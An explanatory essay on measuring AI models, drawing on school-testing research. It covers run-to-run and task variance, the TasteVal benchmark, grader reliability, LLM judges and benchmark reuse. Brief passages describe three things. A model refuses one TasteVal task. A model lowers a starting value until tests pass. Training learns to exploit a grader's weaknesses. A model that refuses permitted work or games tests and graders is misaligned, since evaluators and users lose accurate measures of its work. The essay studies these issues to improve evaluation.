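| 1,000 programs, 1 run | 1,000 | 0.96 | 2.6 points | ±2.5 points |

For the same number of attempts, new programs improve the test more than extra runs do, because they reduce every kind of error and extra runs reduce only the variation between runs. Even with unlimited runs of the same 200 programs, the company could not detect a gap smaller than 3.4 points or bring the margin of error below 4.3. But new programs take time to write, while extra runs need only computing power. If the company has no more good programs, running the existing ones five times is an easy way to improve the test.

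Extra runs help more with ranking two models than with estimating one model's level. They cut the smallest detectable gap between the models by about a third, but the margin of error on one model's level by only a sixth. The difficulty of the programs affects both models equally in a comparison, but it has its full effect on an estimate of one model's level, which will be too high if the 200 programs happened to be easy.

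This difference explains why two recent recommendations that seem to conflict are both sound. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated average accuracy on MMLU and found that differences between questions within a subject caused 72 per cent of the uncertainty. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget mainly on more questions. Wang estimated the difference between two models on the same questions and found that variation between runs usually mattered more than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically have to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if evaluators ignore that both answered the same problems. Accounting for this lowers the figure to about 8, and averaging over many runs as well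 lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Repeated runs can also make results look more certain than they are. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. After 36 runs, a developer may know that a new model is better on the benchmark's 500 tasks, but not whether it would be better on another 500. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published error bars for including only the variation between runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports how many runs each of its tasks needs for a reliability of 0.8, which likewise measures only consistency on that task.

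### Eight research tasks

Agent evaluations often have very few tasks. If a model completes six out of eight, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 41 to 93 per cent, even if the eight are a fair sample.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) faced this problem in *TasteVal*, which measures how well models design AI experiments. Each of its eight tasks sets a research problem, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The tested model decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, carries them out. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on a powerful chip. The researchers tested 20 models, with six runs per task, and recruited 24 human experts to attempt the same tasks.

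A model's main score is a "compute multiplier". If the best expert needed 20 hours of computing to reach a result and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.30 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37). It refused one task, so its score is based on the other seven.

Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval with a hierarchical bootstrap. They repeatedly drew a random set of tasks from the originals, allowing repeats, then drew runs within each task and recalculated the score. The interval therefore reflects uncertainty from both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. Most of the uncertainty came from the tasks, because a model's multiplier often differed by orders of magnitude from one task to another. More runs of the same tasks would have narrowed the interval very little.

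If the tasks caused all of the uncertainty, halving the interval (on a logarithmic scale) would take 28 tasks instead of 7, and the new interval would be roughly 1.6 to 3.2. An expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average and a run of Opus 5.5 cost $282. For the 21 extra tasks, two expert attempts at each would cost about $380,000, and six runs of the model at each would cost about $36,000. Each extra task would also take about 30 hours to design.

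The interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. It holds the experts' best results fixed, although a different two or three experts might have done better or worse on the same task. It also depends on the tasks being a random sample of the research the claim covers, but Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that software can score quickly and clearly. In another experiment, they hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell to 49 per cent of its usual value, but the interval for that figure ran from 19 to 104 per cent, so four tasks were too few to show whether hiding the method made any difference.

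Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend across models than in any one model's score. This is reasonable, because an unusually easy task raises the scores of old and new models together and has less effect on the ratio between them. They estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, with an interval from 1.7 to 5.0 months. But if models are improving faster on quickly scored problems than on other research, this trend is too steep for research in general.

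### When a few tasks are enough

Sometimes a test can include every task in the domain. A firm that wants a model to produce the same twelve reports every month can test it on all twelve. The choice of tasks then adds no error, and the firm needs only enough runs to find out how often the model fails on each report. It should still vary the data that go into the reports, since next month's figures will be different.

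A single task can also be enough to show that something is possible. When Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, that one proof was enough to convince people that a model could do such a thing. Wang makes the same point about important open problems, but adds that most attempts will fail and that a failure provides almost no information. One task can also refute a claim that a model never makes a certain kind of mistake. Neither result shows how often the model succeeds or fails.

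A few tasks are also enough when the difference between models is very large. OpenAI's older model o1 had a multiplier of 0.07 on TasteVal, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.14. That interval is far below the one for Opus 5.5, so more tasks aren't needed to decide which of the two designs better experiments of this kind.

Averaging over many test-takers can also reduce the number of tasks needed. Shavelson and colleagues calculated that five tasks would be enough to rank Californian schools with a coefficient of 0.80 if 100 pupils in each school took them. Estimating one school's level with the same dependability would require 12 tasks with the same 100 pupils. A developer with one new model has no such group to average over. If the developer wants to claim a success rate for a whole kind of work, it will usually learn more from forty one-hour tasks than from five day-long ones, provided the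 shorter tasks still contain the parts of the job that make models fail.

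## How far can graders be trusted?

Adding tasks improves a test only if someone can mark them. In the school experiments and military jobs that Shavelson and colleagues analysed, trained graders added almost no error to the scores. Grading essays, reports and explanations takes more judgement, and many AI evaluations now use another model to make that judgement.

Research on marking describes four common errors. Severity is the habit of giving lower marks than other graders would for the same work. Halo is letting a general impression influence the marks for separate qualities, as when a clearly written account of a program repair also earns a high mark for correctness. Central tendency is avoiding extreme marks, so that excellent and terrible work both receive marks too close to the middle. Drift is a change in a grader's standards over time, such as growing stricter over a week of marking.

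The harm these errors do depends on how people use the marks. A severe grader who marks every script does not change the ranking. But if pupils have different graders, or need a fixed mark to pass, their results depend partly on who marked their work.

### Agreement and chance

Suppose two programmers judge whether each of the model's 200 repairs in the running example is acceptable. Each accepts 160, and they reach the same verdict on 170. Their overall agreement is 85 per cent, but each programmer accepts 15 of the 40 repairs that the other rejects.

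The figure is high mainly because both programmers accept most repairs. If each had accepted 80 per cent at random, they would both have accepted 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and both rejected 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so they would have agreed on 68 per cent by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement exceeds this:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.85 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.53

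The programmers have therefore covered only about half the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

Kappa can also mislead, and is hard to interpret without the pass rates. If both programmers accept 98 per cent of repairs and agree on 97 per cent, kappa is only about 0.23. So few rejections provide little evidence that either programmer can recognise a bad repair.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, points out that Cohen's kappa is suitable only when the same two graders sort every item into unordered categories. On a five-point scale, it treats a one-point disagreement the same as a four-point one, so evaluators need a weighted version. Of the 55 papers on evaluating AI agents that Caban examined, 26 reported no chance-corrected agreement statistic. Caban chose the papers partly to illustrate known problems, so the share across the field may differ.

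### Vermont's portfolios

In 1991–92, Vermont began assessing fourth and eighth graders statewide through portfolios, which were collections of pupils' classwork from the year. The state hoped to avoid the distortions that conventional tests had caused elsewhere. Teachers marked the work on several criteria, each with a four-point scale. Pupils also took a writing test in which everyone answered the same question.

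Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program*, calculated the correlation between two graders' marks for the same work, averaged over the criteria:

| Work | Fourth grade | Eighth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics portfolio | .33 | .33 |
| Writing portfolio, best piece | .35 | .42 |
| Common writing test | .75 | .67 |

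Percentage agreement sometimes made grading look more reliable than it was. On one mathematics criterion, two graders agreed on the marks of 89 per cent of eighth-grade students. But nearly all the students got the lowest mark, so pairing the two graders' marks at random would have produced 85 per cent agreement.

Koretz told Education Week that the scores were essentially meaningless, and the researchers urged Vermont to publish only statewide results. Even some of those were unusable, because random errors spread marks out. In fourth-grade mathematics, 17 per cent of pupils received a 2 for understanding of the task, but Koretz and colleagues estimated that only about 8 per cent deserved that mark. Despite fears of leniency, teachers on average marked their own pupils' writing no more generously than other teachers did.

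Koretz and colleagues could only suggest causes. One was that the tasks varied too much for graders to practise on sample answers to the ones they would mark. In one sample of three schools, 57 mathematics portfolios contained about 80 different tasks, only two of which appeared in more than one school. Another was the demanding rubrics, which required mathematics graders to keep 28 scale points in mind. They also pointed to Vermont's decision to train as many teachers as possible rather than a few thoroughly, which it made because it wanted marking to improve their teaching. Many writing teachers reportedly learned that a mark within one point was "close enough". On a four-point scale, two graders who chose every mark at random would be that close 10 times out of 16.

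The following year, all the graders worked at one site for five days and took part in calibration sessions twice a day, marking pieces that already had agreed scores and discussing their disagreements. Koretz, Klein and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Vermont Portfolio Scores in the 1992-93 School Year*, report the change in the correlation between graders' total scores:

| Portfolio | 1992 | 1993 |
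|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, fourth grade | .60 | .72 |
| Mathematics, eighth grade | .53 | .79 |
| Writing, fourth grade | .49 | .56 |
| Writing, eighth grade | .60 | .63 |

Closer control was apparently enough to make marking consistent in mathematics but not in writing. Graders can mark writing consistently, though, since their totals on the 1992 common test would have correlated at .87 in fourth grade and .82 in eighth. This suggests that the variety of tasks was a cause of the inconsistency, although nobody assigned pupils or graders at random to the two kinds of assessment.

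Reliable grading may not require common tasks. Pittsburgh also used writing portfolios, and Education Week reports that it achieved much higher reliability with a few highly trained graders. According to Stecher's *Portfolio Assessment and Education Reform*, the city developed its rubrics over several years of discussion. Two judges marked each portfolio, and a third arbitrated when their scores differed by more than a point.

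Double marking helps most when graders already agree fairly well. If one grader's marks have reliability *r*, the average of *k* graders has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). To reach 0.80, Vermont's fourth-grade writing portfolios would have needed eight graders per piece, compared with two for the common test. It takes less work to have another grader check a sample of the first grader's marks. According to NCES's *Science Interrater Agreement*, another grader re-marks 5 or 25 per cent of the written answers to the National Assessment's science questions, depending on the sample size, and supervisors use the results to monitor graders.

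### Correcting for a severe grader

When graders differ mainly in severity, a statistical model can adjust for it. The many-facet Rasch model extends item response theory by giving each grader a severity of their own. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, use this version:

log[P(*c* + 1) / P(*c*)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ*c*

P(*c*) is the probability that a grader gives the mark *c*, and P(*c* + 1) is the probability of the next mark up. θ is the quality of the work, ρ is the grader's severity, δ is how hard it is to get high marks on this criterion, and τ*c* is the difficulty of the step from *c* to *c* + 1.

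Suppose a report has a quality of 1, and δ and τ are both 0 for the step from 3 to 4. For a lenient grader with a severity of −0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, so a score of 4 is about 4.5 times as likely as a 3. For a severe grader with a severity of 0.5, a 4 is only about 1.6 times as likely.

Software estimates all these quantities together from the full set of marks. If one grader consistently gives lower marks than others for the same reports, the model attributes the difference to ρ instead of θ. This makes the estimates of θ comparable even between reports marked by different graders.

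This works only if the graders' work overlaps. If one grader marks only the first school's essays and another marks only the second's, nobody can tell a severe grader from a weak school. This version also assumes that a grader is equally severe towards good and bad work, which is wrong for someone who avoids extreme marks. It can compare graders only with one another, unless the data include marks from a trusted reference. If all the graders reward the same irrelevant quality, that quality becomes part of θ.

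### Twelve models mark the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked for the classic errors in model graders. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. Twelve models marked 2,377 essays, usually at least three times each, and the whole project collected 110,571 responses. The essays included 977 in Portuguese, written as practice for Brazil's national secondary-school exam and marked out of 1,000. The rest were in English, and two trained people had marked each one.

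On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe averaged 189 points below. Yet every model's marks correlated with the human marks between .47 and .56, so an evaluator who chose a grader by its correlation with people would have missed the difference in severity. On the English essays, the models' averages spread over 15 to 33 per cent of the scale, while the two trained people differed by about 1 per cent. Eleven models will usually spread further than two people, but after allowing for this, the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

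All five version changes that Sunkavalli tested shifted the average mark significantly, an effect like sudden drift. The largest shift was from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, which marked 133 points lower. A school that made that switch would have seen its pupils' writing appear to decline by about three quarters of a standard deviation.

The evidence on central tendency, the habit of avoiding extreme marks, was mixed. Models seemed to overrate the weakest Portuguese essays and underrate the strongest. But some essays with very low human marks had happened to get a harsh grader, so a second grader, human or model, would tend to mark them higher. To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by one human grader's marks and compared the models' marks with the other grader's. The models still avoided the extremes on two of the four sets of essays, but not on the third, and on the fourth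 they exaggerated the differences between essays.

The planned test of halo suggested that the models were at least as prone to it as people, but the test was flawed because it compared models on the Portuguese essays with people on the English ones. When Sunkavalli compared them on the same English essays with the same criteria, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two people. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved. Asking the models for each criterion's mark in a separate request roughly halved the halo.

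Correcting a model's marks for their average difference from human marks on 100 essays removed most of the severity. With a pass mark of 600, one severe model wrongly failed 56 per cent of all the essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10 per cent but also wrongly passed 16 per cent, so about a quarter of its verdicts were still wrong. A verdict counted as wrong if it disagreed with the marks on Brazilian practice websites, whose graders may not have been very accurate either. Newer models may mark better, but the shifts between versions are a reason to check each one. Re-marking a fixed set of 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts.

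### A reliability figure can describe the answers

Some evaluators have no correct marks to check a grader against, so they borrow reliability statistics from school testing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how such statistics can carry almost no information about the grader. Zhu constructed 210 short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten checklist points was known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 then marked the answers and produced usable output for 180 of them.

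KR-20, a common reliability coefficient, measures how consistently the points on a checklist separate strong answers from weak ones. It was 0.5223 for the model's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts. A perfect grader would have got almost the same figure as the model, so 0.52 is not evidence of an unreliable grader. In simulations with the model's actual error rate of 4.7 per cent, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers varied in quality.

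Two other statistics can be mistaken for the proportion of correct pass or fail decisions. The first, a dependability index, measures how far scores lie from the pass mark. A perfect grader scored between 0.54 and 0.68 on it, depending on the pass mark. The second, Livingston–Lewis accuracy, estimates how often a pass or fail decision matches what the answer would deserve on a much longer checklist. The perfect grader scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on it. The model's real accuracy was between 0.90 and 0.96.

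The model accepted 10.4 per cent of the points that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1 per cent of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist points accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team could start by rewriting those five. Zhu tested only one model, using artificial answers, but whichever model is used, an evaluator needs some answers with known correct marks to learn how accurate a grader is.

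### Graders with the same blind spot

Several graders are better than one only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three graders each misjudge 20 per cent of repairs. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4 per cent of the time. If they all misjudge the same repairs, they agree perfectly, but the majority is still wrong 20 per cent of the time.

Model graders may well share mistakes, since many of them learned from similar text. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* illustrates this with simulated marks for emails in which language learners ask a professor for more time. The simulation made the model graders reward longer emails. Their combined marks still correlated at .88 with the average of three human graders, and every conventional check of agreement was satisfactory. The bias appeared only in a direct test of whether the gap between model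 and human marks grew with email length.

The same simulation shows how to divide a marking budget. The coefficient is for ranking the emails, and a prompt here means one wording of the marking instructions:

| Prompts | Models | Runs of each | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | .84 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | .87 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | .88 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | .93 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | .94 |

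Two prompts with two models are a good start, and about three of each reach .93. Repeating the same request is the least efficient way to use the budget. The exact numbers depend on the variances built into the simulation, so an evaluator should estimate them again for other work. But in Sunkavalli's real data, repetition made a model's marks more stable without making them as accurate as a trained person's. Mixing people and models is another option. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) compared two people with seven models on 120 pieces of writing by learners of Chinese. The people were more reliable overall, and combining human and model marks improved reliability.

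An evaluator might save money by having models mark every answer and people check only those on which the models disagree. Cong and colleagues tested whether the work that is hard for people to judge is also hard for models to judge. They had 17 small models rate 1,600 news article summaries that eight people had already rated. For each group, they used the many-facet Rasch model to predict every rating, then measured how far the actual ratings were from the predictions. A large average gap for a summary on a given criterion meant that the summary was hard for that group to judge in that respect.

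People's and models' estimates of quality correlated at .37, but how difficult they found the judging correlated at only .15. When Cong and colleagues kept just the three expert raters and the larger models, agreement on quality rose to a rank correlation of .69, while agreement on difficulty stayed near zero. Models had more trouble judging whether a summary was consistent with its article, while people had more trouble judging its coherence. People could therefore help with many of the factual checks on which models disagree, but they may still disagree about coherence when models agree. The study measured inconsistency, not error, so we can't tell from it which group was right.

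People can share blind spots as well. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, warn that high agreement between human graders can hide superficial judgements. They recommend checking marks against other evidence, such as whether pupils whose tutors score well actually learn more. They also describe an experiment by Henkel and Hills in which graders decided which of two answers was better instead of giving each a mark. For short reading answers, chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.66 to 0.80, and accuracy also rose. Graders can still disagree when comparing answers, however. The experts in GDPval also compared pieces of work, and they disagreed 29 per cent of the time.

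### Writing for the scorer

Schools had automated graders long before language models. Song, Lee and Jiao trace them to Project Essay Grade, which Ellis Page introduced in 1966. It predicted human marks from features such as essay length and word frequency. Later systems added measures of grammar and organisation.

Essay length predicts marks reasonably well when pupils aren't trying to exploit it, because pupils with more to say tend to write more. Once they know longer essays get higher marks, they can pad their writing. In 2001, researchers at the Educational Testing Service invited experts to write essays that would fool its scoring system, e-rater. One contributor repeated the same text dozens of times and got the top mark. In 2014, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and several students released a program that produced long, grammatical nonsense from a few keywords.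 Commercial scoring software gave some of it high marks.

A scorer whose marks match human marks on ordinary essays may therefore fail on essays written to fool it. Testing organisations have often used the software alongside a human grader, who would notice the nonsense. Language models are harder to fool with gibberish, but AI training can exploit a grader's weaknesses far more thoroughly than a pupil can. If training rewards a model for high marks from a grader, the model can learn over many thousands of attempts to produce whatever that grader marks highly, without anyone intending it. An evaluator should not rely on the grader used in training, and should have people re-mark a sample of the answers that the grader marked highest.

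### When the examinee is abler than the examiner

Teachers usually know more than the pupils they mark, but AI evaluators can no longer assume that they know more than the models they grade. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from experts in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, but physicists in neighbouring specialities would need much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web search and no human hints.

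The researchers initially thought Astra had got several more problems wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions. After the experts corrected the mistakes, Astra's answers to all of those problems were right.

Errors in an answer key lower the scores of the strongest models most. If 3 of 50 reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 94 per cent, while a model that can solve half the problems loses only about 3 percentage points. This makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. When a strong model disagrees with the key, it is worth asking an expert to redo the calculation.

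Evaluators who check only the answers on which the expert and the model disagree can miss errors that the two share. In one four-dimensional problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both used an earlier paper's formulas for five dimensions. If the expert had made the same mistake, the models' wrong answers would have matched the key. Evaluators should therefore also recheck some of the matching answers.

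Chandra and colleagues avoided one source of grading error by using software instead of a model to check answers. Physicists can write the same formula in many equivalent ways, and a model might fail to recognise a correct one, so they asked for numerical results that were hard to guess and that software could compare directly. This worked for nearly all the problems, but two turned out to allow more than one convention, so the answer key had to accept alternatives.

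An examiner can also check some answers that they could not have found themselves. Multiplying two numbers to check a factorisation is much easier than finding the factors. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) relies on this difference. Its 82 unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics were chosen because people can check the decisive claims in a proposed solution fairly clearly.

Mechanical proof checking takes this furthest. Once someone has written a proof in a formal language such as Lean, a program can check every step. Neither fatigue nor a persuasive style affects the result. Checking also requires no insight into the problem, so the program can check proofs that its users could not have found themselves.

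People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended. In the running example, someone might specify that no member of the list is larger than the function's result. The bad repair that starts from −1000 satisfies this for every list, because its result is never smaller than the largest member. For −5000 and −2000, it returns −1000, and the proof checker would rightly accept a proof that the repair meets the specification. Also requiring the result to be in the list would rule the repair out.

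Much of the work that people want from AI has no such specification. A proof can establish that repaired code returns the right number for every list, but not that colleagues will find it easy to maintain. For a legal brief or a lesson plan, even correctness partly depends on judgement. Evaluators can check the citations and calculations separately, but someone still has to judge the whole, and that person may be less capable in the subject than the model.

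## Can one test both guide improvement and certify the result?

In 1967, the philosopher Michael Scriven introduced the terms formative, for evaluating an educational programme to improve it, and summative, for judging it once finished. The psychologist Benjamin Bloom soon applied the terms to pupils. Bennett (2011), in *Formative assessment*, quotes Bloom's aim of providing "feedback and correctives" at each stage of teaching.

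Sadler (1989), in *Formative assessment and the design of instructional systems*, explained that to improve, learners have to know what good work looks like, compare their own work with it, and do something that narrows the gap. Sadler counts information as feedback only if someone uses it to narrow the gap. Grades often don't qualify, because they show pupils how good their work is but not what to change.

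Black and Wiliam (1998) adopted this condition in *Assessment and Classroom Learning*, so the same test can be formative in one classroom and not in another. One of their examples is the pair of equations 3a = 24 and a + b = 16. Many pupils find that both letters equal 8 but decide the problem is impossible, because in most textbook examples each letter stands for a different number. A teacher who sees only a mark of zero may conclude that these pupils cannot do the algebra, but one who asks how they got stuck can quickly explain that two letters can stand for the same number.

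### How much does feedback help?

Black and Wiliam read about 250 publications in full and concluded that formative assessment produces some of the largest gains ever reported in education. In a study by Ruth Butler, 200 Israeli pupils worked on tasks that called for original ideas and received comments, grades, praise or nothing. Those who received comments later scored one standard deviation higher than the other groups, which did not differ significantly. Black and Wiliam illustrated the scale of large gains by noting that an effect of 0.7 standard deviations would lift an average country such as England into the world's top five in mathematics.

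A shorter article Black and Wiliam published the same year gave a range of 0.4 to 0.7. Other writers repeated it as the result of a meta-analysis, which statistically pools many studies. But Black and Wiliam had explicitly declined to do one, because the studies were too different for an average to mean much. Bennett calls the range "the educational equivalent of urban legend". *Meta-Analytic Methodology and Conclusions about the Efficacy of Formative Assessment* (Briggs, Ruiz-Primo and colleagues, 2012) traces it largely to a 1986 article about special education. Bennett adds that feedback can do harm. In a meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, its average effect on performance was 0.41, but 38 per cent of the effects were negative.

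In 2011, Kingston and Nash pooled 13 studies of formative assessment that met their criteria, which gave 42 estimates with an average effect of 0.20. Briggs and colleagues doubt this figure too. They knew of two eligible studies that Kingston and Nash had left out, with effects ranging from −0.06 to 0.88, and one that should not have been included because it had no control group. An *Erratum* (2015) removed that study and relabelled eight science studies that the original had counted as reading. The estimate for science roughly doubled, to 0.19, but the overall average stayed at about 0.20.

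The choice of outcome test may matter more than any of these corrections. Briggs and colleagues point out that a formative test is sometimes almost indistinguishable from the outcome test. Some of the reported gains may therefore be score inflation.

*The Effect of Embedding Formative Assessment on Pupil Attainment* (Anders, Foliano and colleagues, 2022) reports a large English trial that avoided this problem by using national examinations. The researchers randomly assigned 140 secondary schools to carry on as usual or to join a two-year programme in which teachers met monthly to plan and discuss formative techniques, and observed each other's lessons. Across 25,393 pupils, those in programme schools scored 0.09 standard deviations higher, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.01 to 0.18. The researchers had designed the trial to detect an effect of 0.20, so they could not rule out chance at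 the usual threshold.

An effect of 0.7 would move a pupil from the middle of the national distribution to the 76th percentile, an effect of 0.2 to the 58th, and an effect of 0.09 to the 54th. The trial measured the benefit of a light programme of support for teachers when many English schools already used formative assessment, so it does not show that feedback itself is nearly useless. The Education Endowment Foundation's *EFA evaluation report* equates the gain to two months' extra progress. When the foundation later expanded the programme, it cost £2.02 per pupil a year, according to its *Embedding Formative Assessment*, so even a small effect could be worth the money. But testing an AI model more often may not improve it, because the benefit depends, as in schools, on what someone does with the results.

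### Who learns when a model takes the test?

Sadler notes that both teachers and students use feedback. An AI developer's staff can use it as teachers do, by changing the training in response to the model's mistakes. The model can also learn directly from the result if the developer uses the score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

Sadler thought that pupils could not become experts until they could judge their own work. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this, because it changes the model whether or not the model can tell good work from bad. A reward of 0 or 1 is even less informative than a grade, but a model can make up for that with thousands of attempts. Sadler wanted formative assessment to spare pupils this kind of trial and error.

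Trial and error can also discourage thinking. Black and Wiliam describe a study in which children aged nine to eleven worked on problems about angles, either on paper or in Logo, a programming language that showed the result of each attempt immediately. The children reasoned at a higher level on paper. The researchers thought that instant feedback had encouraged the children using Logo to keep adjusting their answers instead. In the running example, a model that can rerun the tests after every change might lower the function's starting value from 0 to −10, then −100, then −1000, until every test passes. If training rewards the result, the model may learn to do the same with other programs.

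When a user points out a mistake in conversation, the model may correct its answer, but its parameters usually stay the same, so the next user may see the same mistake.

### What a diagnostic report adds to a score

The developer's staff can learn very little about what to change from a leaderboard score of 82 per cent. The company could sort its 200 programs by kind of fault and have a programmer read the 36 failures.

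| Kind of fault | Programs | Repaired | What the failures have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop runs too many or too few times | 70 | 66 | Nothing obvious |
| Wrong condition | 60 | 56 | Nothing obvious |
| Wrong starting value | 30 | 12 | 15 of the 18 repairs work only for some numbers |
| Missing case, such as an empty list | 40 | 30 | 8 of the 10 repairs are correct, but in a format the software rejects |

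The company might now add training examples about starting values. The failures on missing cases need a clearer instruction about format, and more training on them would waste effort.

Each line of the report is less certain than the total because it rests on fewer items. With 12 repairs out of 30, the model's true success rate on wrong starting values could plausibly be from 25 to 58 per cent. The explanation in the last column is also only a hypothesis. Bennett argues that formative assessment can fail because a teacher may misread what a pupil's answers show, or may read them correctly but choose the wrong lesson. The company could check this explanation by writing 20 new programs with wrong starting values and varying the numbers. It would need another set to find out whether the extra training had worked.

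A set of items that works well for diagnosis may work badly for certification. If the company adds 100 more programs with wrong starting values to study the weakness, and the model still repairs 40 per cent of them, its total score falls from 82 to 68 per cent. The score falls even though the model has not changed, because the benchmark now contains far more of the faults the model repairs least often.

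### Tests for half-trained models

Developers also want results long before a model is finished, so they can abandon a bad choice of data or design. Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, invited researchers to design tests of scientific knowledge for this purpose. The organisers trained small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and gave participants snapshots taken during the first 200 billion.

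On MMLU, the snapshots' scores were mostly noise. Larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones, and only one model scored clearly higher than the rest, after about 180 billion tokens. When the organisers presented the questions as text to complete, without a list of options, the scores separated the models by size throughout. The models had learned some science but could not yet handle the multiple-choice format. Yagoubi and colleagues compare this to school, where teachers do not set differential equations for pupils who have not mastered algebra.

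The competition scored each proposed test on three criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | What a good test does |
|---|---|---|
| Signal quality | 50% | Its scores rise consistently during training, without jumping about |
| Scientific content | 40% | A model trained on scientific text beats one trained on general web text |
| Consistent ranking | 10% | The better of two model designs early in training is still better later |

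HellaSwag, for example, gave a clear signal early in training, but models trained on scientific text scored about the same on it as models trained on general text. It would not help a developer choose the better data for teaching science.

These criteria are better suited to choosing tests that guide improvement than tests that certify the result. The ranking criterion compares a test's early results with later results on the same test, so a test could do well on it without predicting anything about the finished model's usefulness. The organisers hid the snapshots taken after 200 billion tokens to stop participants from tailoring their tests to them. But participants saw their overall score after each submission, and part of that score depended on the hidden snapshots, so they could learn something about those snapshots by submitting repeatedly.

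### What each look at a test gives away

A developer learns about a hidden benchmark in the same way. Suppose the developer changes its training and the number of repaired programs rises from 164 to 167. The new version may be better, or it may have been lucky on three programs. If the developer keeps every change that raises the score and drops the rest, the score will come to reflect luck as well as real improvement. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) points out that this problem arises even if the test set stays hidden and no item gets into the training data.

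Suppose a developer tests *k* models on the same *n* items. If the developer chooses all the models before seeing any results, the largest expected gap between a model's score and its true success rate is on the order of √(log *k* / *n*). If each model can depend on earlier results, the worst case is on the order of √(*k* / *n*). *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) gives both formulas. With 1,000 models and 10,000 items, the formulas give about 2.6 and 32 percentage points, but they omit constant factors, so they show how fast the error can grow rather than its exact size.

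Coin tosses show where the difference comes from. If someone answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, and does this 1,000 times, the best set of answers will typically score about 51.6 per cent. Each score reveals whether that set is right slightly more or slightly less than half the time. An attacker can reverse the answers in each set that scored below 50 per cent, then take the majority answer to each question across all 1,000 sets. The combined answers will score about 60 per cent, but the same method would get only half of new questions right. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the worst case resembles ensembling, an ordinary technique of combining several models.

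In practice, reusing a test has usually done much less damage. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set after years of use, newer models still outperformed older ones. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that new test sets for two other image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, also revealed little or no overfitting from reuse. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* cites an analysis of more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants repeatedly submit models to a leaderboard. The analysis found little evidence of severe overfitting.

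There are several likely reasons. Developers are trying to build good models, not to reconstruct the answer key. Competing models also tend to make the same mistakes, so luck inflates the best score among 1,000 models far less than the best score among 1,000 sets of coin tosses. Finally, many benchmarks have more than two possible answers to each question. Knowing that an answer is wrong reveals the right one on a yes-or-no test, but leaves nine possibilities when there are ten options.

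This evidence is less reassuring for a company that uses its benchmark for diagnosis. Kaggle entrants mostly see a score, whereas the company has read all 36 failures. It can write a thousand programs with wrong starting values to train the model on, and the model will probably improve more on those 30 items than on kinds of fault the benchmark doesn't include. The test therefore stops being a fair sample of the domain sooner when its reports are more useful to the developer.

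Statistical remedies work by giving developers less information. One method, the Ladder, updates a leaderboard only when a model beats the previous best by a sufficient margin, so a developer cannot advance through a series of small, lucky gains. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes another. It compares a model's score on the hidden items with its score on the training data, and reveals noisy information about the hidden items only when the two scores differ noticeably. Both methods let developers reuse a test set many more times, but the company would not learn from either why its model fails on starting values.

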